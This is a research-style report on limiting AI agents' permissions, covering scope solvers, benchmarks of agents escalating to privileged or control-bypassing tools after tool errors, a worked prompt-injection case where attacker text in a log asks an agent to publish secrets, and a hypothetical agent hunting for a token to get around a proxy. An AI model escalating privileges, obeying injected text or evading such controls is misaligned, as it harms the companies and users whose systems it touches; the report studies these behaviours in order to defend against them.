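Companies have long assigned permissions by role because nobody could issue an employee new ones for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this reason does not apply to agents. Their tasks arrive as text, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns the work. But if several different sets of permissions would each be enough for the task, the software needs a rule for choosing between them.

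*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with such a rule. The system runs between the agent and the services and holds the user's credentials, so the agent never sees them.

1. Before any task, the software reads each vendor's documentation and records which methods each scope allows.
2. The agent receives a request and submits a plan, which lists the tool calls it intends to make.
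3. For each service, a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan.
4. If the agent lacks any of those scopes, the user can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.
5. The software checks every later call against the approved scopes, and attaches the user's credential only if they allow it.

It might seem enough in step 3 to take the narrowest scope for each call and combine them. That can fail when several scopes allow the same call, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. One slightly broader scope may cover two calls that would otherwise take two scopes. Zhu and colleagues therefore use integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. For each scope s, the variable x(s) is 1 if the solver selects it and 0 if not:

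minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s)

subject to Σ x(s) ≥ 1 for each planned call, where the second sum includes only the scopes that allow that call

The condition ensures that the selected scopes together allow every call. By default, a scope's weight is the number of methods it allows.

In the toy case, `checkout_manage` and `company_read` both have a total weight of 3, so the solver could return either without showing the user the other. If the company counted muting alerts as five operations, the total for `checkout_manage` would rise to 7 and the solver would return `company_read`. Giving finance reports a high weight instead would make it return `checkout_manage`. The weights determine which set the solver returns, and Zhu and colleagues leave them for developers and users to set.

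In the BigQuery example, the solver's default cost would give the diagnostic agent `bigquery`, with 142 reads and 144 writes, over `cloud-platform.read-only`, with 504 reads and 61 writes, because 286 is less than 565. If each write counts as w reads, the totals become 142 + 144w and 504 + 61w, which are equal when w is about 4.4. A company that considers a write more than 4.4 times as risky as a read would therefore want `cloud-platform.read-only`. Most companies would probably put the ratio for a diagnostic agent far higher.

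The default cost also counts an operation twice when two scopes both allow it. Suppose one scope allows reading logs and two minor operations, and a second allows reading traces and the same two minor operations. Together they allow four operations but have a cost of 6. A third scope that allows all four and one more has a cost of 5, so the solver would choose it even though it grants more access. Counting each operation only once across the combined scopes would avoid this but make the calculation more complicated.

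#### Comparing the solver with language models

Zhu and colleagues also asked five language models to select the scopes for plans in ten applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. The proprietary models, such as GPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the solver's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and the open ones in 20% to 34%. Any sufficient grant with a higher total weight than the solver's counted as overprivileged. A model that chose a broad read-only scope over a narrow one with write access would therefore be marked wrong for a defensible choice. But many of the open models' errors were grants too small for the plan, which would be wrong under any weights.

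The solver was more clearly useful for checking shipped products. Zhu and colleagues compared the access that nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with what their advertised functions needed, and found that six requested too much. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allow 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra access let it modify and delete emails, although the product only offered to read them.

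#### When the plan changes

A diagnostic agent has to revise its plan as it learns more. With each revision, MiniScope keeps the scopes the user has already granted and finds the smallest addition to them. In principle, the agent could end up with more permissions than it would have needed if it had known all the calls at the start.

Xu's simulation suggests that this seldom happens with Google's scopes. It covered 23,448 workflows of two to eight methods, each within one API. In at least 98.8% of them, a program that took the narrowest sufficient scope at every step ended with the smallest grant for the whole workflow. Even when the program took the widest minimal grant at every step, it exceeded that smallest grant in only 5.5% of workflows. Requesting access gradually therefore rarely results in excess access on Google, though Xu didn't run the same simulation on Graph, where ties are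 much more common.

### What six models chose

An agent can also select its own scopes, without a solver. Xu tested how well six frontier models, each from a different company, do this. In the first test, every option was a minimal grant for the task, and the models saw only the permissions' names. In the second, they also saw how many operations each grant allows. The third used 285 Graph tasks and mixed minimal grants with larger ones. Xu told the models to choose the grant with the least additional access.

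| Test | Decisions | Chose the grant with the fewest operations | Chose a grant that was smallest on all four measures | Chose a grant that another option matched or beat on every measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal grants, names only | 588 | 54.6% | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| Minimal grants, names and number of operations | 588 | 79.9% | 52.9% | 12.9% |
| Minimal and larger grants | 1,708 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 22.1% |

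In the third test, the models chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, so they would score nearly perfectly on a benchmark that checks only for unnecessary access. Some of the remaining differences are matters of preference, as with BigQuery, and in many cases no option was smallest on all four measures. But the choices counted in the last column are hard to defend on any view of the risks, because another available grant was at least as small on every measure and smaller on one. In 18.1% of the decisions, the chosen grant allowed at least twice as many operations as the narrowest option.

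The models were also inconsistent. When Xu repeated a choice five times with some randomness in the output, a model gave the same answer all five times in 73.7% of cases. The same model could therefore end up with different access in two investigations of the same fault.

These choices were made from a fixed list of grants that all worked. A real agent writes its own request and could request too little access or name a scope that doesn't exist, so its results might well be worse.

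Showing the models the number of operations helped a great deal. Three of the six then took the narrowest grant at least 95.9% of the time, and the other three did so 53.1% to 76.5% of the time. A company could show these counts with little effort wherever it has the vendor's table. Xu recommends showing the competing grants to whoever approves the access. That makes sense when someone sets up an agent, but an engineer in the middle of an incident has little time to compare 27 services with 144 writes. The company could decide in advance that its diagnostic agents take the grant with the fewest writes and, in a tie, the one that reaches the fewest services.

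## What agents do with access they do not need

Unneeded permissions do harm only if someone or something uses them. Xu's tests showed which permissions models choose. Other experiments start with an agent that already has both narrow and powerful tools, and record which ones it calls.

### How often agents reach for the more powerful tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built the benchmark ToolPrivBench from 544 simulated tasks in eight fields. Each task comes with six tools, any one of which can complete it. Three are standard, and three have higher privileges, such as administrator rights or a way around the usual checks. For example, an agent can return a production service to its previous version by triggering a rollback through the deployment system or by using a command that bypasses the cluster's controls. Two language models and then human reviewers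 checked that the standard tools were sufficient.

The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. The powerful tools work on the first call. The over-privileged use rate is the share of tasks in which the agent calls a powerful tool within five turns and before trying every standard tool.

| Model | All 544 tasks | 56 infrastructure tasks |
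|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 51.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 53.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 7.1% |

Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%, and three stayed below 10%. Newer models have since replaced them, so the rates are a poor guide to any agent a company would connect today. The spread between models is more informative, because it shows that two agents with identical permissions can pose very different risks.

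The infrastructure tasks, which include managing cloud services and debugging live software, most resemble the checkout investigation. Nine of the eleven models did worse on them than overall. Yang and colleagues suggest that troubleshooting makes a powerful operation look like a legitimate response to a failure. But the sample is small, and Claude's 7.1% represents four tasks.

Removing write permissions wouldn't prevent all of this behaviour. In 99 of the tasks, the powerful tools expose more data than the task needs. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose such a tool too early in 38.4% of these tasks, GPT-5.2 in 10.1% and Claude in 1.0%.

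#### What failures do

GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool as its first call in only 5 tasks. It chose a powerful tool after trying one standard tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two standard tools in 35.

A later experiment compared the same tasks with and without the tool errors. When every tool worked on the first try, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. With the errors, their rates of over-privileged use were 56.6% and 63.4%. Most over-privileged use by these two models was therefore a reaction to tool failure. A diagnostic agent works in these conditions, since it starts when something is already broken and its own queries may time out.

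### Labels, instructions and training

That comparison comes from Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*. In October, they ran all 544 tasks on eight models under five conditions. The first added nothing. The second told the model to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after a failure. The third ended each tool's description with a label such as "administer, cost 9/10". The fourth combined the instruction and the labels, and the fifth used labels in the same format that gave only a response time.

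The table shows the over-privileged use rate for the five larger models, followed by the share of tasks they completed without any powerful tool.

| Model | Nothing added | Labels | Instruction | Both | Completed without a powerful tool: nothing added → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
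| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

Privilege labels alone cut the rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, with the largest reduction on Qwen3.5-397B. Response-time labels didn't lower it on any model, so the reduction came from the information about privilege.

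But the rate overstates the improvement. An agent that tries all three standard tools once and then uses a powerful one doesn't count as over-privileged, even though a retry would have worked. When Parkinson and colleagues added the labels, the share of tasks with this delayed escalation rose by 15.1 percentage points on Qwen3.5-397B. In one task, the model had to publish an article. With the labels, it got three errors and then called the same powerful tool it had chosen without the labels. When it was also given the instruction, it retried the first tool and succeeded.

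Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without the added instruction. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failures. This is safe for a production system, but a diagnostic agent that gives up after three timeouts isn't much use. The instruction raised completion to 32.0%.

The Model Context Protocol already lets a server attach hints about what a tool does, so a company could easily add labels. The company would have to control where the labels come from, because an attacker who can edit a tool's description can also edit its label. Parkinson and colleagues regard labels as a complement to enforcement, since a model can ignore them. This fits their results, in which five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the tasks without using a powerful tool, even in the best condition.

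#### Retraining the model

Yang and colleagues tried to change the models' preference for powerful tools. They trained three small Qwen models, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model earned 1 point for finishing with only standard tools and lost 1 for using a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones. Qwen3-8B's over-privileged use rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%.

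The side effects were small. The most affected model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 79.4 to 76.1 on a test of tool selection and from 95.2 to 93.3 on school mathematics. None of Qwen3-8B's scores on the three general tests fell by more than a point.

The training used the same pattern of errors as the test, so the improvement may be less general than it looks. The benchmark also has no task that only a powerful tool can complete. A model could score perfectly by never escalating, so the results don't show whether the retrained models would still ask for more access when a task required it, as the checkout investigation would have.

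Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from using access they do not need. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It made two models much better at refusing them, but the rate at which the models used more access than they needed fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.

### Controls outside the model

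AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every tool call against a written policy before it runs. The model's tendencies then matter less, because software blocks any call the policy forbids. Writing such a policy is difficult when nobody knows the task's steps in advance. Four research designs approach this problem differently.

#### Progent: rules that can shrink but not grow

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint receives the user's request, the list of tools and, later, the results of the agent's calls.

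1. A language model reads the request and the tool list, before the agent has read any outside text, and writes the first rules. A rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments.
2. The checkpoint compares each call with the rules, without using a model. It blocks any call that matches no rule and sends the agent an error with the reason.
3. After each call, a language model decides whether the rules might need to change. It sees the call but not the result, so hostile text in the result can't affect this decision.
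4. If a change may be necessary, the model reads the result and drafts new rules.
5. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. If they don't, they take effect at once. If they do, they need approval.

A new policy takes effect automatically only when the current policy already allows every call the new one would allow. Xu uses the same containment test to compare grants, but here it applies to calls with their arguments. When a new policy would allow additional calls, a company can send all such changes to a person, refuse them all, accept them all or set a rule for each tool.

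Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks that include hostile text meant to redirect the agent. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many of its real tasks either way. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the approver accepted every expansion of the agent's permissions, to simulate a careless user. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so a careful user would have had few requests to answer.

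Most of the remaining failures on the second benchmark involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Progent also doesn't address attacks that use only permitted calls. In Pasquini and colleagues' study, for instance, planted log text led agents to recommend a harmful repair, which an agent can do with only the read access it is allowed.

The AgentDojo result is also less informative for a diagnostic agent like the checkout agent, which mostly reads data. Shi and colleagues allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools from the start, so the low attack rate is little evidence of how well Progent would limit what an agent can read.

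#### AgenTRIM: a different set of tools at each step

In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) blame the tools an agent is allowed to use more than its reasoning. Their system checks the agent's tools before deployment. During a task, it uses the current step to select which tools the agent can use. It therefore acts earlier than a checkpoint that waits for the agent to call a tool.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives the reason for limiting an agent's tools at every step: an injected instruction, a mistaken plan or a single slip can trigger any risky tool that the model can see. The paper's filter hides a risky tool, even a useful one, until trusted evidence shows that someone authorised its use. Making the filter penalise risk more heavily makes the agent safer but lets it complete fewer tasks.

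Betser and colleagues also tested their system on AgentDojo, where a result from Shi and colleagues shows how filtering can fail. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler filter that chose the tools once, before the task, and ignored their arguments. The simpler filter stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate work, because it could only allow or remove whole tools. A filter that chooses tools at each step should do better, but a log search tool can still read every other service's logs as well as checkout's unless something checks the arguments. Filtering can also leave the agent unaware that it lacks a tool. If the database monitoring tool isn't on the list, the agent gets no error to report to the engineer.

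#### PAuth: permissions worked out from the request

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) moves the decision about whether to allow an agent's call to the service that receives it. Its system, PAuth, treats the user's written request as permission for exactly the operations the request implies. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account, the agent is permitted only the operations needed to make that payment.

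1. The user signs the text, and software sends it to both the card company and the bank.
2. A language model at each service translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the call that the service should expect. For the bank, that is a transfer to the card company of the balance divided by four.
3. The card company returns a balance of $1,200 with a digital signature, so the agent can't alter the figure unnoticed.
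4. The agent requests the transfer and passes on the signed balance.
5. The bank verifies the signature and calculates $300. It accepts a transfer of that amount, but for $301 or a different recipient it asks the user first.

In tests on 100 tasks with complete instructions, PAuth accepted every legitimate task and stopped all 634 calls that the researchers had altered. Two of the researchers also read the expected calls for all 100 tasks and found no errors.

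The wording of those tasks mattered a great deal. With their original wording, 29 of the 100 tasks led the agent to ask the user a question. One task asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" without naming any. Sharma and colleagues count asking as the correct response, but it still interrupts the user, and requests at work are often worded like this.

"Why is checkout failing?" is a much harder case because it determines the arguments of almost none of the agent's calls. Each search depends on how the agent interprets the last result, and PAuth treats a model's interpretation as a value that no call can match, so the engineer would face a question at nearly every step. PAuth fits the repair better than the diagnosis because "Restore checkout's connection limit to 50" implies a single call, and the service could refuse anything else. The AWS agent's session policy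 limits an approved change in a similar way, but there an engineer must first approve the operation separately.

Each service also has to run a language model and receive the user's full request. Translating a task cost $0.002 to $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and this cost applies separately to each service involved.

#### Elastic least privilege: access with a running cost

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes making privilege something that an agent pays for by the minute. The input is a request for extra access. The component that issues credentials makes the decision and enforces it:

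1. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, which cost nothing.
2. It can see what each further permission would cost before it chooses a tool.
3. The issuer refuses any request outside the limits set by the owner, and any that would complete a forbidden combination.
4. It grants other requests as short leases if the agent's budget can support them, and otherwise asks the owner.
5. The access ends when the lease expires, when the agent gives it up or when the budget runs out. The budget then refills over time.

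The cost per minute is

s · Σ h · w

where the sum includes every extra permission the agent holds. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and grows with repeated requests. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination, which here consists of untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that sends data out or changes something. A session with one of the three has s = 1.5, and with two it has s = 3. The issuer never grants the third.

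Checkout's logs contain customer data and text from outsiders, so the agent's multiplier would be 3 from the start. Reading the reporting job's logs as well would use 3 units a minute (1 × 3). In the proposal's example, the budget refills at 5 units a minute, so the agent could follow the fault into the finance team's system without waking anyone, if the owner had included that system in the limits.

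The same rule would keep the agent from making the repair. A session that has read the logs already has two of the three properties, and changing production would add the third. The session keeps those two properties even after the agent gives up its access, because the agent may still have the data in its working memory. The owner would have to make an exception or hand the repair to a separate session with cleaned input.

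Nobody has yet built and tested the complete design. Parkinson and colleagues tested the labels, which are one part of it, without leases or a budget. In an illustrative simulation, a hijacked agent requested access to one private repository after another. It held eight before its budget ran out and the issuer withdrew them all, and the forbidden combination prevented it from publishing anything. The parameters were chosen to show how the mechanism works, so these figures aren't evidence of how it would perform.

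An attacker could also use up the budget and leave the agent without access during an incident. The limits apply only to credentials that the issuer controls, not to a personal token that the agent finds on the engineer's machine.

### The checkout investigation under Progent

Progent is the easiest of the four to apply to the checkout example, because it works with ordinary tools and checks their arguments. Suppose the engineer's agent runs on a personal credential that can read and change most of the shop's systems. The engineer asks it to find out why checkout has been failing since 14:00, and the language model writes these rules:

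| The agent may | On condition that |
|---|---|
| Search logs and traces | The service is checkout and the period starts at 13:30 or later |
| Read deployments, commits and build runs | The repository is checkout's |
| Read a function's settings | Its name begins with `production-checkout-` |
| Read alert rules | They have the tag `service:checkout` |

These rules are narrower than the shop's combined Datadog, GitHub and AWS permissions because they also limit the time window. But *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that an error in such a policy can open a vulnerability or break something that should work. If the log rule checked only the start of a query, for example, it would also accept `service:checkout OR service:payroll`.

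#### A correct refusal

An attacker has sent the checkout function a series of faulty requests, and their text is now in the error log. In it, the attacker describes a known payment fault and asks for the function's settings to be posted in a public GitHub issue so that support staff can release a fix. The agent reads this while searching the log for timeouts.

The language model that maintains Progent's rules also reads the instruction to create an issue, and it drafts a rule that would allow the agent to do so. The solver finds that the new rules would permit calls the old ones did not, so Progent asks the engineer to approve the change, and the engineer declines. When the agent tries to create the issue anyway, Progent blocks the call. Without Progent, the engineer's token would have allowed the call, and the issue would have made any password in the settings public.

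#### A false refusal

A false refusal is a blocked call that the task needed. For example, an agent sees that payments are waiting for a database connection. To find out what else was using the orders table, it tries to search the logs of every service that shares the database. No rule allows this search, so Progent blocks it, although it would have led the agent to the finance team's reporting job.

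The model drafts a wider rule, and the solver again reports an expansion. The solver can't distinguish this request from the attacker's, because both involve calls outside the old rules and began with text in a log. If the shop automatically refuses every expansion, it stops the attack but rolls back a harmless release, as it did before. If it accepts every expansion, the agent finds the lock but may also publish the settings.

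The engineer can tell the two apart in a few seconds if the request names the tool and its arguments. A rule for each tool would avoid that delay. The shop could approve wider log and database searches automatically and ask a person about anything that writes or sends data. This seems the best setting for a diagnostic agent, as long as the agent has no other way to send out what it reads. The shop would have to accept that a misled agent could read more than the incident requires.

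Unlike a Datadog restriction query, Progent returns an error with a reason, so the agent can tell the engineer what it could not check.

But the standard error message also includes an instruction to try other tools or arguments, and ToolPrivBench showed that many models respond to errors by choosing a more powerful tool. For the benchmark, Yang and colleagues used only temporary faults and deliberately excluded messages such as "permission denied", so it is unknown whether a refusal has the same effect. The question matters most for coding agents, which usually have a built-in command line. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, calls to built-in tools don't pass through it. An agent that can't search the logs through the MCP server could then use the command line to find the engineer's token and query Datadog directly.

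## How broad personal credentials build up when employees connect tools themselves

Engineers who leave an agent a token with all their own permissions usually do so unintentionally. They connect a tool by following the setup guide, and the credential stays valid long after they have forgotten about it.

### One engineer's access over six years

The engineer on call for checkout joined the online shop in 2020. This example uses real defaults but invented dates and numbers.

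The engineer began on the finance team's reports, moved to search in 2022 and joined checkout in 2024. Each team gave the engineer access to its repositories, logs and cloud resources, which the work required. Nobody removed the old access. For a few months after the first move, the finance team still had questions for the engineer, and later nobody had a reason to think about the access. By 2026 the engineer can change code in 140 repositories, most of which have nothing to do with checkout.

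In January 2026 the engineer connects a coding agent to GitHub, and the setup guide calls for a personal access token. Rather than configure a fine-grained token, they create a classic one and tick a single box, `repo`. The token lets the agent read and change all 140 repositories that the engineer can. When the engineer gets access to another repository in March, the same token works there too.

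Similarly, a Datadog application key has all the permissions of the person who created it unless it is given scopes. Datadog's guide to scopes advises granting only the minimum, since an application that reads dashboards, for example, doesn't need permission to delete users. But the engineer has to choose the scopes, and the key works just as well without them.

The agent needs these credentials every time it starts, so the engineer saves them on the laptop. Coding agents also store their own logins there. Claude Code, for example, keeps tokens in a local file, according to Security Arsenal's description of password-stealing malware. Such malware doesn't need administrator rights, because it runs under the engineer's account and can open the same files.

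An assistant that runs in the browser keeps its credentials on the vendor's servers instead. According to the security company Bold Security, when someone connects Claude to Slack on the web, Claude's developer, Anthropic, forwards every call through its own proxy. The user's company then has no credential file on a laptop to protect, but it depends on the vendor to keep the credentials safe.

Many of these connections renew themselves with refresh tokens. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that OAuth tokens can survive password changes and that companies rarely check them after the first approval.

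In April the engineer tries a second tool, a chat assistant that summarises incidents. It can't use the coding agent's credentials, so the engineer approves new connections to GitHub, Datadog and Slack. Two weeks later they stop using the assistant but don't remove the connections.

In September the engineer moves to the warehouse team. If the shop removes them from checkout's repositories, the GitHub token loses access to those too, because it can't exceed its owner's permissions. But the token keeps its other access, and it gains access to the warehouse team's repositories when the engineer does. An agent connected for checkout work can now change the warehouse's shipping software, although nobody at the shop decided that it should.

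### Why engineers accept the defaults

A narrow credential takes more work to set up than a broad one. For the GitHub part of the checkout investigation, the engineer would have to select one repository and set four permissions to read. Datadog would require five more permissions, and AWS would require a written policy. The engineer would also have to guess which of these the agent will need before the first incident happens. A broad token avoids this work, and if it later causes harm, most of the harm would fall on the company.

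Scope names are a poor guide to the access they grant. `repo` covers more than the single repository its name suggests. Datadog's `slos_corrections` has no "write" in its name, but it lets an application change the recorded status of service level objectives, which are targets such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. The application can do this even if the user has no permission to edit the objectives themselves.

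Microsoft's permission names follow a more regular pattern, which *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes as resource, operation and constraint. `User.Read` lets an application read the profile of the person who signed in, while `User.Read.All` lets it read the profiles of everyone in the organisation. An employee has to notice the word "All" on the consent page and know what it means.

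Errors also lead people to grant broad access. An agent that lacks a scope stops with an error, perhaps in the middle of an incident, and an engineer who loses twenty minutes to this will probably grant more scopes next time. Unnecessary scopes cause no errors, so nothing prompts the engineer to remove them.

According to Cloud Wars, Claude's connections to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive mirror the user's existing permissions, so an employee can't use Claude to open a colleague's private files. This doesn't protect against a misled agent, which can misuse anything the employee is allowed to see.

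A connector, the ready-made link between an assistant and another service, may also change after the employee approves it. The security vendor PromptArmor compared earlier and later versions of popular connectors. Slack's went from 14 tools to 32, and from one permission scope to 34. The connector for Miro, an online whiteboard, went from 5 tools to 31, and the number that can write rose from 1 to 15. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in these findings and picked these as notable cases, so they aren't typical rates of change. A new tool may fit within the scopes already granted, so an employee who connected a whiteboard to read it may later have an agent that can delete things from it.

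### Counting the grants

Suppose the shop has 200 engineers. Each uses a coding agent and a chat assistant, and connects both to six systems: Datadog, GitHub, AWS, Slack, the ticket system and the document store. If every connection has its own grant, the total is

200 engineers × 6 systems × 2 AI clients = 2,400 grants

This is the number if everyone connects everything. If the average engineer connected one client to three systems, there would be 600 tokens. The count could also be higher than the formula gives, because an engineer who gets a new laptop may create new tokens and leave the old ones valid.

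Adopting a seventh system adds up to 400 grants to the total, and adopting a third AI client adds up to 1,200. If a tenth of the engineers change teams each year, 20 people a year keep up to 240 grants that nobody issued for their new jobs. Each of the six systems can list only its own grants, at most 400, so the shop can't find the total in any one place.

Vendors have begun to offer alternatives to individual setup. Since June, administrators have been able to set up some of Claude's connectors through the company's login system, according to Winsome Marketing (2026). Tenable describes how Anthropic's Claude Tag has its own identity in shared Slack channels, with permissions that an administrator sets once. In direct messages, it still uses the sender's connectors.

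### The engineer's reach and the investigation's needs

The checkout investigation started with twelve read-only permissions across three systems. The table compares them with what the engineer's own credentials allow. The right-hand column is part of the same invented example.

| System | What the investigation's grant allowed | What the engineer's credentials allow |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Reading code, reviews, deployments and build runs in one repository | Reading and changing 140 repositories |
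| Datadog | Reading alert rules, traces and checkout's logs | Reading every team's logs; creating monitors and muting hosts |
| AWS | Reading checkout's function settings and logs, and metrics in one region | Reading and changing most functions and databases in production |

Some of the extra access would have been useful. The engineer once worked on the finance team's reports and can still read their logs and code. With the engineer's credentials, the agent could have traced the lock on the orders table to the reporting job and perhaps avoided an unnecessary rollback.

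This is the best argument for letting an agent use a personal credential, but it supports only broader read access. The agent didn't need permission to change any of the 140 repositories to find the lock. It also had the useful access only because the engineer on call had once worked in finance. With a colleague's credential, the same agent would have had less evidence and might well have blamed the release again. A company that wants its agent to see shared systems should grant that access deliberately, so that the diagnosis doesn't depend on who is on call.

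### What Microsoft 365 applications request

The best available measurement of consent grants comes from Microsoft 365, where employees and administrators connect outside applications to their email, files, calendars and chats. Longo and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino studied the permissions these applications request. Some of the applications are AI assistants, but none is a diagnostic agent.

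The researchers found 8,232 applications listed in Microsoft's marketplace, which doesn't publish their full permissions, so they built software that installed applications in a test account and then read the permissions. This worked for 432. They added data from two other Microsoft stores and from their own university, and ended up with 1,069 applications that had both a usable description and a list of permissions.

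Longo and colleagues conclude that the rest don't make the information public. That is a little too strong, since some of the failed installations involved applications that requested no permissions, and others needed an extra registration step. But the consent pages are inconsistent. The Wikipedia application could be installed in Word, in Teams or from the marketplace, and only Teams gave any information about permissions.

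The applications requested between 1 and 32 permissions each. About a fifth of the AI meeting assistants requested more than ten. Among the AI translation tools, almost 40% needed only one, while others offering similar functions asked for 10 to 20.

To find unusual requests, the researchers sorted the applications into 24 topics by their descriptions and ran three detection methods within each topic. All three flagged the same 139 applications, or 13%. A language model, GPT-5.2, then compared the permissions of the most unusual applications with their descriptions. It most often judged that the permissions fitted the product but were risky, usually because they were too broad. For example, a mind-mapping tool needed to save its maps but requested a permission that covers all files in the organisation, and a holiday tracker could change every employee's calendar.

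An application can be unusual for good reasons, so the 13% isn't a rate of excessive access. Longo and colleagues inspected eight of the flagged applications by hand and report that six had permissions that were excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions support that judgment for only four. Of the other four, one requested too little for its purpose, two requested only narrow permissions, and one had broad permissions that its function seemed to justify.

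The method also misses broad access that is common within a topic. Two self-described notification tools request permission to read Teams conversations, but they didn't stand out because many other notification tools request the same access. An employee who compares a new tool with similar ones could be misled in the same way.

At the university, which has more than 35,000 users, 285 applications were in use in May 2025, all with their default permissions. Shortly afterwards, Microsoft changed its recommended settings so that an administrator has to approve new applications. The figure counts applications rather than individual grants, so any of the 285 might have had one user or thousands. The study also doesn't show which permissions the applications used. It supports the modest conclusion that people who click "accept" often can't see how much they are granting, and that some products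 ask for far more than they seem to need. Zhu and colleagues' check of ChatGPT and Claude connectors supports the same conclusion.

### How one employee's grant led to the Vercel breach

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems. The attack began at Context.ai, a small company that makes AI tools. Both companies published accounts of the attack on 19 April. Vercel (2026) added to its bulletin over the following days and declared the incident closed on 16 October.

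Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's AI agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel wasn't a customer, but according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google settings appear to have let employees grant such permissions on their own.

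The two accounts together give this sequence:

1. In March, an intruder got into Context.ai's systems on AWS. Context.ai noticed and stopped the intrusion, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, and informed one customer. It also shut down the suite and the AWS environment behind it.
2. Before the shutdown, the intruder had probably copied OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users. Context.ai learned this only in April, partly from information that Vercel supplied.
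3. The attacker used this access to take over the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, which holds their work email and files.
4. From there the attacker got into the employee's Vercel account, and then into one of Vercel's internal environments.
5. The attacker listed customers' environment variables and decrypted those that the customers hadn't marked as sensitive.

Vercel lets customers mark a variable that holds a password or key as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later. Trend Micro, which sells security software, reports that this protection was off by default. It estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, and lists Datadog keys and GitHub tokens among the typical contents. One person's consent to Context.ai's tool for making slides could therefore have given an attacker a way into the monitoring and code systems of companies that had never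 used it.

Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers. A wider search of its logs found a few more affected accounts, as well as a few compromised accounts that appeared unrelated to this incident. Its bulletin gives no totals. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and Socket to confirm that the attacker hadn't altered any of Vercel's published software packages. This mattered because many developers build their websites with those packages.

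Several other claims circulated at the time, and they are less certain:

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Password-stealing malware called Lumma infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February | The security company Hudson Rock and the news site CyberScoop | Trend Micro treats it as confirmed; neither company's own account mentions it |
| AI made the attackers much faster | Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch | A strong suspicion, in Rauch's words; the bulletin mentions only their speed and knowledge of Vercel's products |
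| A key stored only at Vercel had leaked by 10 April, nine days before the disclosure | One customer, who had received a warning from OpenAI | A single report |
| About 580 employee records, source code and internal tokens were for sale | A forum seller who claimed links to the criminal group ShinyHunters | Unverified; known members of the group denied involvement |

Early analyses were unreliable too. Trend Micro first dated the start of the attack to June 2024, then corrected this to February 2026, which cut the estimate of the attackers' time inside from 22 months to about two. It also withdrew its suggestion that customers' secrets had been exposed across the whole platform.

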